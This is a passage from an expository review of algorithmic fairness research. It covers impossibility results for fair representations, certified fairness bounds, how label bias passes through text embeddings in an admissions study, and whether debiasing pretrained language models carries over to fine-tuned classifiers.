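A group's acceptance rate is TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate), where FPR is the false positive rate. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so their acceptance rates differ by

(TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates).

Parity requires this product to be zero. If the base rates differ, the TPR must equal the FPR, so the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate and is useless. Complete removal therefore makes equalized odds impossible for any useful classifier when base rates differ. For example, in the middle row of the table of best possible results, the classifier accepts 75% of the qualified people in group a and all of them in group b. The conflict that He and colleagues found between global erasure and conditional leakage has the same cause.

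When groups have equal base rates, equalized odds is possible, but removing all group information from a representation doesn't guarantee it. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, call the belief that it does a common misunderstanding. They point out that classifiers using such a representation can still be maximally unfair in their true and false positive rates.

Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the representation records only whether a person has changed jobs recently. Half of each group has, so the representation contains no information about group membership. But the people who have changed jobs are the qualified ones in group a and the unqualified ones in group b. A classifier that accepts everyone who has changed jobs therefore accepts 50% of each group, including all the qualified people in group a and none in group b. Real features are rarely this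 extreme, but a feature that predicts the label better in one group than in the other can cause a smaller gap in the same way.

Premise 4 is therefore true for demographic parity and false for equalized odds. Equalized odds would be guaranteed if the representation were independent of group membership among people with the same label, but the designer needs to know the task's labels to meet that condition.

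### Malicious users and changing populations

The promise of Zemel and colleagues was also meant to hold for tasks that the designer of the representation does not know about. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, argue that this is "basically a futile effort". What a representation must guarantee, in their account, depends on who will use it:

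- A malicious user wants to discriminate, so every classifier on the representation has to be fair.
- An accuracy-driven user ignores fairness, so the most accurate classifiers have to be fair.
- A fairness-driven user wants a fair and accurate classifier, so at least one has to exist.

Whether a representation is safe can depend on who uses it. In the invented example of linear erasure, a user who wants accuracy would choose the threshold that accepts exactly the qualified people, but a malicious user could choose the one with a TPR gap of 100 points. Zemel and colleagues promise a guarantee that covers malicious users too.

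Lechner and colleagues prove that no classifier that accepts some people and rejects others can satisfy even demographic parity in every population. The proof starts by finding an accepted person in one group and a rejected person in the other. If the classifier accepts and rejects people only within the same group, we can pick anyone from the other group. The classifier's decision on that person is the opposite of its decision on someone in the first group, so those two people form the pair. In a population where half the people are like one member of the pair and half are like the other, the classifier accepts everyone in one group and no one in the other. A representation can therefore guarantee demographic parity in every population only if it makes everyone look identical.

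That population is extreme, but ordinary changes can also break parity. Suppose the representation records only whether an applicant has a degree, and 40% of each group in a city has one. A lender that accepts applicants with degrees and rejects the rest satisfies parity across the city. But at one branch, 70% of the applicants from group a and 30% of those from group b have degrees. There, the same classifier on the same representation produces a gap of 40 percentage points between the groups' acceptance rates.

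In *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, Lechner and Ben-David (2022) attribute the apparent conflict between their results and earlier positive ones to definitions that don't specify the population. Zemel and colleagues, for instance, define parity for a "random element" of each group without saying which population it is drawn from. A designer usually can't know the relevant population in advance, since university applicants, for example, differ by program and year.

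Demographic parity compares the acceptance rates within each group, so it breaks when the kinds of people within a group change, as in the example with degrees, but not when only the groups' relative sizes change. This makes another of their examples less convincing. They imagine a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants, and argue that the branch's ratio is the relevant one.

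### Two tasks on one representation

For a single task, a designer can guarantee equalized odds, even against a malicious user, by making the representation contain only the true label. All qualified people then look the same, and so do all unqualified people, so no classifier can treat the groups differently within a label. But the representation is useless for any task with different labels.

Lechner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If two tasks have different labels on the same population, and base rates differ between groups in at least one of them, no representation can both allow a perfect classifier for each task and ensure that every classifier satisfies equalized odds on both. The theorem's statement omits one exception, which occurs when one task's labels are exactly the reverse of the other's.

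To see why, suppose the tasks are to predict who will repay a loan and who will finish a training course. A malicious admissions officer could use the perfect loan classifier to decide who gets into the course. This satisfies equalized odds only if the two groups have the same share of people who would repay, both among those who would finish the course and among those who would not. A malicious lender could also use the perfect course classifier to decide who gets a loan, and equalized odds would then require the same condition with the tasks swapped.

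Each group can be sorted into four types: people who would do both, only repay, only finish, or neither. Under the first condition, the two groups have the same ratio of "both" to "only finish" and the same ratio of "only repay" to "neither". Under the second, they have the same ratio of "both" to "only repay" and the same ratio of "only finish" to "neither". If all four types exist in each group, these ratios determine the share of every type, so the shares are also the same. The two groups then have equal base rates in each task, which contradicts the assumption.

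The theorem refutes the promise that any classification algorithm using the representation will be fair, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary developers will produce unfair classifiers. A developer who wants accuracy and uses the same representation would choose the perfect classifier for the task, which satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors. The theorem also assumes that perfect classifiers exist, and Lechner and colleagues leave the case of imperfect ones to later work.

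### Deleting a feature can help or harm

Lechner and colleagues prove that when developers aim for accuracy but achieve it imperfectly, deleting the same feature can make their classifiers either less fair or fairer, depending on which other features the classifiers use, even when the population is the same.

Suppose each group has ten qualified and ten unqualified people. One unqualified member of group b differs from several qualified people in only one feature. If a classifier trained to maximize accuracy can't tell these people apart, it accepts them all, because most are qualified.

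| | False positive rate, group a | False positive rate, group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other features sort everyone else correctly, feature kept | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Other features sort everyone else correctly, feature deleted | 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| Other features also misplace one unqualified member of group a, feature kept | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| Other features also misplace one unqualified member of group a, feature deleted | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

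In the last row, deletion closes the gap only by adding an error. Erasing a direction from an embedding is also a kind of deletion, so nobody can predict its effect on the TPR gap from the direction alone. Consistent with this, Prost and colleagues found that hard debiasing widened the gap and strong debiasing narrowed it.

Deleting features can never increase the worst unfairness a malicious user can cause, because it leaves the user fewer classifiers to choose from. But two features that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Lechner and colleagues construct a pair of yes-or-no features, each of which is "yes" for half of each group. The two features always agree in one group and always differ in the other, so together they identify the group exactly, even though neither gives any information about it alone.

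This matters for systems that join several representations, such as the admissions model of Isley and colleagues, which combined embeddings of essays, letters and other documents. Removing gender from each embedding separately would not guarantee that the combined embedding contained no information about gender.

### Guarantees when the population is known

Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that demographic parity is achievable if the designer has data from the population that the classifier will judge, and most published methods assume the designer does. With that data, the designer can ensure parity on that population for any number of users and tasks. But someone must check the representation again whenever the population changes, which removes much of the appeal of debiasing it once for everyone.

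Shen and colleagues accept the assumption and ask which other criteria can be guaranteed when the designer doesn't know the task. Their guarantee requires the representation to predict the task's label as well as hide the group. If it does both perfectly, all seven criteria they consider hold, including equalized odds. This is because the label can then be read off the representation. Since the representation has the same distribution in both groups, the representation and label together do too, and the representation also has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label. Both conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates.

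Shen and colleagues prove that when both properties hold only approximately, each criterion is violated by at most a constant times the larger of the two shortfalls. The constant depends on the base rates and group sizes. Shen and colleagues compute the exact limits by linear programming. If base rates differ, the two properties conflict, so beyond some point the designer can't reduce one shortfall without increasing the other.

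They tested this on the Adult dataset with a method that learns to reconstruct the input while matching the distributions of men and women. The method lowered balanced accuracy from 84.6% to 57.3% for a network predicting gender, and from 81.1% to 68.1% for the income classifier. The table compares the gaps between men and women, in percentage points, with those from reconstruction alone.

| Gap | Reconstruction only | With matching | Guaranteed limit with matching |
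|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 17.7 | 2.9 | 14.6 |
| True positive rate | 9.6 | 3.8 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 10.8 | 1.0 | 52.6 |

All the gaps shrank, but the guarantee for the true positive rate (TPR) was uninformative because it limited the gap only to 100 points or more, and no gap can exceed 100. The guarantees were more useful on images of objects whose colour, the protected attribute, was unrelated to the task. When the classifier predicted the background, with 96% balanced accuracy, the limit on the TPR gap was 10.6 points and the measured gap was 0.4.

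Shen and colleagues consider weak guarantees on hard tasks a minor problem because nobody is likely to deploy an inaccurate classifier. This is less reassuring given the Adult result, where the income classifier performed well above chance but still had no guarantee on its true positive rate. The 14.6-point limit on the acceptance gap equals 2 × 57.3 − 100, so it holds only if no other model can predict gender better than the network they used.

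### Certificates for any classifier

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) solves this last problem by making it easy to find the best possible rule for guessing a person's group. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation, so a classifier cannot distinguish between people in the same cell.

Suppose the representation has three cells, containing 50%, 30% and 20% of group a and 40%, 30% and 30% of group b. The most unfair classifier accepts only the cells where group a is overrepresented. Here that is the first cell, so the acceptance rates are 50% and 40%, and no classifier on this representation can have a gap above 10 points.

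In practice, the designer has to estimate these shares from a sample. FARE therefore computes an upper confidence limit for how well the group can be guessed in each cell and combines the limits into a bound, or certificate, that holds with 95% confidence. It makes no assumption about the classifier or the shape of the data. Larger cells give tighter limits, but fewer cells preserve less information about the task. These are some of the results for predicting income from Californian census data, with sex as the protected attribute, where always guessing the more common label is right 64% of the time:

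| Emphasis of the tree | Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured parity gap | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Fairness | 8 | 77.3% | 0.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Balanced | 20 | 80.3% | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 points | 30.3 points |

The second row gives a useful guarantee with a moderate loss of accuracy. The guarantee in the last row allows a gap five times as large as the measured one. On a set of health records, with age as the protected attribute, a classifier with 79.3% accuracy had a gap of 26.2 points and a certified limit of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all 24 had gaps below the limit. The certificate was therefore valid, but a limit of 39.1 points is too high to show that a classifier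 is fair.

Demographic parity doesn't involve labels, so the certificate also covers new tasks on the same population. The researchers tried five such tasks, each predicting a different group of medical conditions. Among classifiers with a measured gap of at most 20 points, the most accurate had certified limits ranging from 48 to 73 points.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for text embeddings, since the experiments used tables of personal data. Sorting biographies into 50 cells would discard most of what distinguishes them. K-means clustering, the obvious way to divide an embedding into cells, gave much worse results than the tree on the Californian data because it ignores fairness when forming clusters.

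FARE's certificate covers only the population the sample came from. Results worsened somewhat when the researchers fitted the encoder to 2015 census data and tested it on 2016 data.

A designer can certify equalized odds by running the procedure separately on the people with each label. This requires the labels of a particular task, so the certificate no longer covers tasks the designer doesn't know about. If the labels are wrong for one group, the procedure also compares the wrong sets of people.

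## How biased labels reach the classifier through the embedding

Premise 5 is that the task's labels and samples add no bias of their own. This is hard to test on real labels because nobody knows how biased they are. Isley and colleagues therefore added a bias of known size to the scores of the 1,112 applicants in their admissions study. They then measured how much of that bias reappeared in models trained on text embeddings, and whether removing gender information prevented this.

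### A known advantage for men

Most applicants had received between 10 and 17 points from the admissions officers, and Isley and colleagues treated these scores as the truth. To create biased labels, they drew a random number for each applicant from a distribution with mean b and standard deviation 1. They added these numbers to men's scores and subtracted them from women's, which shifted the average gap between men's and women's labels by 2b in the men's favour. They trained models with b ranging from 0 to 2.5 and assumed that the program would admit the top 20% by predicted score.

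They measured each model's bias with a correspondence test, which compares decisions on inputs that differ only in signals of group membership. A language model prepared male-presenting and female-presenting versions of each applicant's essays, résumé and letters. The versions differed in names, pronouns, titles and details such as membership in a fraternity or sorority. If X is the file and T(X, m) and T(X, f) are its two versions, the bias of a model h is the average difference between their scores:

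bias_T(h) = E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))].

A positive value means that the model favours men.

### How much bias a model inherits

Proposition 2 in the paper gives the bias of a model that predicts the biased labels as well as its representation allows. It assumes that the label error depends only on gender, averaging β_m for men and β_f for women. Let π be the probability, judging from the representation, that the applicant is a man. The expected error in that applicant's label is then

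π·β_m + (1 − π)·β_f = β_f + (β_m − β_f)·π.

The model adds this amount to its prediction of the true score. When we subtract the female version's score from the male version's, the constant β_f cancels, leaving

bias_T = baseline bias + (β_m − β_f) × average of [π(T(X, m)) − π(T(X, f))].

The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the true scores. The last factor is how strongly the representation reveals gender. It is measured by how much the probability of being a man changes when the gender cues change. Isley and colleagues estimated this factor at 0.91 for OpenAI's embeddings.

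With b = 1, the label advantage β_m − β_f is 2 points, so the labels add 2 × 0.91 = 1.82 points to the model's bias. The baseline bias was about −0.65 points, in favour of women, so the total is about 1.2 points in favour of men. The measured biases matched the formula almost perfectly. The formula also implies that the two biases cancel at b ≈ 0.36, where a correspondence test would detect no bias even though the labels are biased.

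A ridge regression predicted applicants' gender from the embeddings with an AUROC of 0.996, but a high AUROC doesn't determine how much bias a model inherits. Another embedding model, mxbai-embed-large, had an AUROC of 0.982, yet changing the gender cues moved the predicted probability by only 0.67. By the same formula, its embeddings would pass on 1.34 points of bias instead of 1.82.

As b increased, the share of women in the admitted class fell, reaching almost zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the class fell too, because the model was replacing women with men who had lower true scores.

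### Bias from correct labels

The baseline of −0.65 shows that a model can be biased without any added label bias. Proposition 3 explains how this can happen even when the labels are correct. For the best linear predictor of the true score Y from a representation R,

bias_T = sᵀ Var(R)⁻¹ Cov(R, Y),

where s is the average change in R from the female version to the male version. The rest of the formula gives the regression weights. Label error does not appear in it. The model is biased whenever the features that reveal gender have weights that do not cancel out, and they can acquire such weights by standing in for a qualification missing from R.

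Suppose half the applicants are women, and the true score is 14 for applicants who are strong in mathematics and 10 for everyone else. Suppose also that 60% of the women and 40% of the men are strong in mathematics. If the representation records only gender, the best prediction is 12.4 for a woman and 11.6 for a man. The bias is −0.8, although the true scores depend only on mathematics. If the representation also recorded mathematics, the bias would be zero.

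Isley and colleagues believe that their embeddings were missing relevant information in this way. After they adjusted for a detailed list of qualifications, the officers' scores showed no significant gender gap (0.17 points in favour of men, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). The officers had apparently not favoured women, so the embedding model's bias towards women probably came from the representation.

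Proposition 3 also offers another explanation for the failure of Amazon's experimental recruiting models. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported that the company trained the models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models penalized the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. In the first version of their paper, Isley and colleagues attributed these penalties to biased hiring data. But fair decisions could produce the same penalties if male applicants were stronger on average in some respect that the models failed to capture.

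Some of Dastin's details fit this explanation. The models gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing code, and often recommended unqualified people. But biased hiring decisions would also have led the models to penalize "women's", and we can't tell from the published facts which was responsible. The cause affects the remedy, because correcting the labels does not supply a missing qualification. Amazon edited the models to ignore the particular terms, but Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways.

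### Redaction, orthogonalization and marginalization

Isley and colleagues tested three common ways of keeping gender out of a model's predictions.

Redaction removes gender cues from the text before it is embedded, for instance by replacing "he" with "they". The male and female versions of a file then become identical, so the correspondence test always gives a bias of zero. But a model could still predict gender from the redacted embeddings with an AUROC of 0.813, so a classifier could learn the bias in the labels from subtler differences between men's and women's files.

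As a rough estimate, if there are equally many men and women, and the evidence of gender follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, an AUROC of 0.813 implies that π averages about 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women. With b = 1, the biased labels would then shift the average gap between actual men and women by 2 × 0.30 = 0.6 points in the men's favour, while the gap measured by the correspondence test would be zero.

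Résumés have the same problem. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, removed names, email addresses, hobbies and gendered words such as "waitress" from applications to eight American IT firms. Even among men and women matched on experience, education and skills, a language model predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.82. Using the debiased word embedding of Bolukbasi and colleagues lowered the AUROC of a simpler classifier only from 0.68 to 0.67.

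Orthogonalization is meant to make the representation independent of gender. Isley and colleagues used it to make every feature uncorrelated with gender, as LEACE does. The orthogonalized models still showed moderate bias in the correspondence test, even though a ridge regression on such features should learn almost none of the added label bias. They also admitted a lower-scoring class than models using the rubric features described below.

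Isley and colleagues suggest that orthogonalization pushed decisions towards demographic parity and so ignored real differences between the male and female applicants. The earlier example of linear erasure shows how this can bias a correspondence test. Erasure left a single coordinate, the qualification label with 0.6 subtracted for members of the more qualified group. If we change a person's group signals but not their qualifications, that coordinate changes by 0.6, and any score based on it changes too.

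Marginalization scores both versions of every file and uses a weighted average of the two scores, so its bias in the correspondence test is also zero by design. It generally worked better than the other two methods, probably because the model learned from the original files, where names and pronouns reveal gender most clearly. Most of the label bias would then attach to those cues, and averaging removes their effect.

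However, the averaging also removes the effect behind the baseline, in which female cues served as a proxy for qualifications that the embedding missed. Without those cues, the model underrated women. Marginalized models admitted substantially fewer women than models using rubric features, and the class they admitted was much less academically prepared.

### Features chosen from a rubric

Isley and colleagues propose replacing the text embedding with numerical measures of an applicant's qualifications. They worked with the admissions staff to list 396 measures that matter in reviewing an application: 335 from transcripts, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. Examples are the grade in microeconomics, the strength of a recommender's endorsement and the clarity of an essay. GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, extracted the measures from each file.

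Models trained on these features showed almost no bias in the correspondence test at any value of b. The classes they selected were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores. The features still carried some gender information (AUROC 0.617). The table compares the representations at b = 1, and its last column uses the same rough calculation as for redaction.

| Representation | AUROC for gender | Inherited bias between versions of one file | Inherited gap between actual men and women |
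|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.996 | 1.82 points | About 1.8 points |
| Embedding of redacted text | 0.813 | 0 | About 0.6 points |
| Rubric features | 0.617 | Close to 0 | About 0.1 points |

Adding the text embedding to the rubric features made predictions of the biased labels more accurate and predictions of the true scores less accurate. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, explain how extra information can do harm. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Each of that person's offences was more likely to lead to an arrest, so they have probably committed fewer, but they are also more likely to be arrested again. If the neighbourhood itself has little influence on crime, a model trained to predict arrests will use the neighbourhood to rank the wrong person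 as more dangerous.

They prove that adding a feature cannot reduce a model's squared error on the true label if, among people with the same values for the other features, the predictions of the model with that feature have zero or negative correlation with the true label. In the admissions study, the officers based their scores almost entirely on what the rubric covers, so the embedding adds little information about the true score to a model that already has the rubric features. It does add information about gender, which helps the model predict the biased label.

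Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on a bias they had not added themselves, which comes from using medical spending as a proxy for need. They trained models on a synthetic dataset based on real patient records. A model that used only 128 features about current health identified more patients with at least three chronic diseases than a model that used those features plus demographics and past spending. It also selected more Black patients at every program size.

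### Who writes the rubric

Experiments support fixing the criteria in advance. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked people to choose between male and female applicants for gender-stereotyped jobs. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender had. When they committed to criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared. ASCD, an association for educators, describes an experiment in which teachers graded a child's story that mentioned a brother called either Dashawn or Connor. Teachers who saw "Dashawn" were 4.7 percentage points less likely to rate the writing at grade level, but the difference nearly vanished when teachers used a scoring rubric.

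Isley and colleagues did not fix the admissions rubric in advance in this sense. They began with the officers' scoring guide and revised the list when preliminary model scores differed dramatically from the officers' judgement. If the officers had undervalued some kind of experience, the rubric could easily have omitted it. The comparison also favours the rubric, because it treats the officers' scores as the truth, and a representation designed to capture what the officers look for should predict those scores well.

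Other measures of quality partly address this objection. The rubric models selected classes whose previous grades and scores on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, were competitive with those from the other methods but not always the best. Isley and colleagues also ran a test that used the first-year grades of students who enrolled in 2024 as the ground truth, again with an added bias for men. The rubric models selected students with higher grades than the embedding models did. But all of these students had already been admitted, so the test doesn't cover applicants whom the officers wrongly rejected.

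### Whether the scoring model is biased

A language model that fills in the rubric may be biased too. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found moderate race and gender disparities when language models rated applicants for teaching jobs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested models on otherwise identical applications and found that the result depended on the model. GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited men to interviews 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. The paper did not test GPT-5 mini, which scored the admissions rubric.

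Isley and colleagues checked their scoring model by running it on both versions of each file. Most rubric scores barely changed, but some shifted detectably. They did not repeat the scoring with another language model.

This check misses any bias linked to wording that the two versions share. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that recommendation letters tend to describe women as warm and men as assertive. They asked language models to estimate salaries for résumés with the same work history, varying the name and pronouns separately from the descriptive wording. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the male name and pronouns raised it in four.

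If GPT-5 mini also treats assertive wording as stronger praise, it will underrate women's letters. The correspondence test would not detect this because it leaves such wording unchanged. The models that Keita and colleagues tested are mostly older than GPT-5 mini. Stereotypes can also affect a salary estimate more than a grade copied from a transcript, so the 39 measures taken from letters are the most exposed to this bias.

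### Artificial bias and real bias

The officers' scores, which the study treats as the truth, may themselves be biased. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) found that officers in the same program gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after adjusting for quality and for whether AI had actually written them. In the latest cycle, 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones submitted at least one such essay. The program prohibits AI writing, so a penalty may be justified, but a commercial detector did not confirm about a third of the officers' suspicions. The rubric study's scores come from that same cycle, when the program overhauled its admissions process, so it is unclear how much the penalty affected them.

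The added bias was also unusually simple, because it depended only on gender, as Proposition 2 requires. Real evaluators may also overvalue qualifications that are more common among men. To simulate this, Isley and colleagues rewarded applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and penalized everyone else. The rubric models still showed almost no bias in the correspondence test and admitted more women than the embedding models. But as the reward grew, the true scores of the rubric models' admitted classes fell, eventually below those of the classes the embedding models admitted.

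The rubric includes an applicant's major, so the models learned to overvalue certain majors directly. Removing gender information from a representation does not prevent this, because a model can learn the distorted weights without access to applicants' gender.

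## Experiments that change the representation and measure the classifier

The evidence so far concerns one premise at a time. A more direct test of the whole inference is to change a representation, build a classifier on it and measure whether the classifier's disparities change. Prost and colleagues did this with fixed word vectors and found that hard debiasing increased the disparities. Experiments with pretrained language models have had mixed results, and the clearest success comes from a setting where nobody trains the model after changing its representations.

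### Debiasing before fine-tuning

In 2022, Steed and colleagues tested the bias transfer hypothesis on RoBERTa with two tasks: predicting occupations from the scrubbed version of Bias in Bios, and flagging toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. Toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless comments that mention certain groups. For the occupation task, they measured intrinsic bias by how strongly the pretrained model favored "she" or "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". For the toxicity task, they measured how negative the model's completions were for sentences about 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

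Before fine-tuning the model, they added random noise to its word embeddings, skipped pretraining by starting from random weights, or applied Sent-debias, which subtracts γ times a vector's component in a gender subspace. The standard strength is γ = 1, and they tried values from −50 to 50. The correlations in the table are between the classifier's bias for each occupation or identity term after these changes and its bias when the model was unmodified.

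| Change before fine-tuning | Occupation accuracy | Correlation with original bias | Toxicity accuracy | Correlation with original bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 1 | 94.3% | 1 |
| Uniform noise | 82.1% | 0.67 | 93.1% | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 78.6% | 0.90 | 80.4% | 0.78 |
| No pretraining | 80.4% | 0.93 | 67.4% | 0.64 |
| Sent-debias, γ = 50 | – | 0.96 | – | – |

A correlation of 0.96 means that the pattern of gaps across occupations was nearly the same. The correlation would be just as high if every gap had halved, but the gaps hardly changed in size either. At every strength of Sent-debias, the classifier recognised surgeons with "he/him" pronouns about 1.3 times as often as those with "she/her" pronouns.

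The extreme strengths are a weaker test than they seem because they keep all the gender information. With γ = 50, Sent-debias multiplies the gender component of a vector by −49, and fine-tuning can undo this by rescaling some weights. Only γ = 1 deletes the component, and the disparities were about the same at that strength too.

In the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias. The largest biases, such as the one affecting comments that contain "gay", did not shrink.

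Steed and colleagues then used regressions to compare the influence of the pretrained model and the task data. For occupations, the intrinsic score alone explained 3% of the variation in the unmodified model's TPR ratios. Adding the share of "she/her" biographies in each occupation raised this to 50%, and the coefficient on the intrinsic score changed from slightly positive to slightly negative. Across all modified versions of the pretrained model, a 10-point increase in that share was associated with a 6.5% increase in the TPR ratio.

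They conclude that the task data explains most of the bias after fine-tuning. The occupation results support this better than the toxicity results do. In the toxicity task, controlling for how often each identity term appeared in toxic comments barely changed the coefficient on the intrinsic score (0.57 without the control, 0.59 with it), so the pretrained model's associations still predicted which terms the classifier would treat unfairly.

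### Why balancing the task data did not help

If the share of women in an occupation explains the gap, balancing the numbers of women and men should close it. Steed and colleagues tested this by discarding biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation had equal numbers of both pronouns. The TPR ratios barely changed, and their correlation with the original ratios was 0.94.

One reason is that the share of women is only a proxy for bias in the data. Balancing changes the number of men's and women's biographies but not how people wrote them. Suppose 60% of male surgeons' biographies mention operations, compared with 40% of female surgeons'. Discarding male surgeons' biographies at random leaves both percentages as they were, so a classifier that relies on mentions of operations will still identify a larger share of the men than of the women.

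The other reason is that a pretrained model already has associations that the task data need not supply. The toxicity task shows this best, because Steed and colleagues could delete every mention of an identity term from the training comments. These are the correlations with the original pattern of bias:

| | Identity terms kept | Identity terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

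Either the pretrained model or the task data is enough to reproduce much of the pattern, which disappears only when both sources are gone. This explains why debiasing the model or cleaning the task data alone can fail even if both sources matter. The pretrained classifier labelled the word "gay" as toxic even without context. The bottom row is weaker evidence than the top one because the model without pretraining was much less accurate.

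### A fairer classifier on an unchanged representation

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, debiased the task data rather than the representation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the debiased data and then examined its representation. Their probe measured compression, which is higher when gender is easier to extract. They also froze each fine-tuned model and trained a new classification layer on the original, unbalanced biographies.

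| Training biographies | Compression | Correlation of TPR gap with share of women | Same correlation with a new classification layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by duplicating the scarcer gender | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by discarding the commoner gender | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding biographies made the classifier much less stereotyped but did not significantly change how easily the probe could extract gender. Most of the bias returned with the new layer. Scrubbing removed more gender information from the representation than any other method but barely improved the classifier.

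They also trained a classification layer on balanced biographies without fine-tuning RoBERTa. The correlation was 0.15, lower than in any row of the table, even though gender was easier to extract from the original RoBERTa (10.12) than from any of the fine-tuned models. Training on balanced data can therefore make a classifier less stereotyped without debiasing its representation. The improvement is in the classifier, so anyone who trains a new classifier on the same representation with ordinary task data will not get it.

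The benefit of balancing conflicts with what Steed and colleagues found. Steed and colleagues' biographies had no names or pronouns. Orgad and colleagues kept both in their data, where balancing stops "she" from being a clue to occupation. The two groups also used different bias measures and test sets, and neither tested which of these differences matters.

Debiasing task data can also change the representation. In coreference resolution, Orgad and colleagues added copies of the training sentences with male entities replaced by female ones. The difference in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 6.6 to 2.3 points, and compression fell from 1.98 to 1.50. When they trained a new classification layer on the original data, the F1 difference rose only to 3.7 points.

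### Mitigation that carried over to new tasks

Fine-tuning does not always erase earlier bias mitigation. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while reducing its bias. They then discarded the classification layer and fine-tuned the rest of the model on new data with no further mitigation.

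For hate speech, the mitigation penalized the model whenever deleting a group term such as "Muslim" changed its prediction. The scores in the table add up how far the false positive rate for sentences about each group was from the overall rate, so lower scores are fairer. The hate speech datasets came from two online platforms, Gab and Stormfront.

| First task, then new task | New task only | First task without mitigation | First task with mitigation | Mitigation on the new task itself |
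|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab, then the other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Within one dataset, the mitigation clearly carried over. Between datasets, most of the improvement came from first training on another hate speech task. The mitigation itself added less than two points, which is within or close to the variation between runs. Mitigating bias on the new task worked much better in all three cases.

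For tweets in African American English, however, mitigation on an earlier task worked better than mitigation on the task itself. The classifier left 78.8% of these tweets unflagged with no mitigation, 81.2% with mitigation on the earlier task, and 77.5% with the same adversarial method applied to the task itself. Transfer from Bias in Bios to coreference resolution failed, as the gap was 9.3 points, compared with 8.0 points without the first task.

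Jin and colleagues suggest why the effect of mitigation can survive training on a new task. After mitigation, the group terms had little influence on predictions, and small changes to the weights hardly altered that influence, so the model began the new task relying little on those terms. Their method also changed how the model used these words in a closely related task, whereas Sent-debias changes only the positions of vectors. Freezing the mitigated model did not reliably protect the effect. It lowered the disparity score when they moved from Stormfront to Gab but raised it in the other direction, and it reduced accuracy on the new task in both cases.

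### Balancing a model's answers before the task

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Arzaghi and colleagues tried a debiasing method designed for newer models: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. They trained each model on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", to which it could answer "women" or "men". The training minimizes

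L = −λ₁L_unlearn + λ₂L_learn + λ₃L_gap + λ₄L_norm,

where the λs are positive weights.

- L_unlearn is −log p(stereotyped answer). Because of the minus sign in front of λ₁, training makes this answer less likely.
- L_learn is −log p(anti-stereotyped answer), so training makes this answer more likely.
- L_gap is the squared difference between the two probabilities.
- L_norm measures how far the model's predictions on neutral questions have moved from those of the original model.

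The gap term prevents overcorrection. Without it, Gemma assigned almost all the probability to the anti-stereotyped answers, which only reverses the bias. When the term was included, Llama's probability for the stereotyped answer fell from 78% to 53%. The average gap between the two answers shrank from 0.560 to 0.059 for Llama, from 0.614 to 0.092 for Gemma and from 0.418 to 0.029 for Phi.

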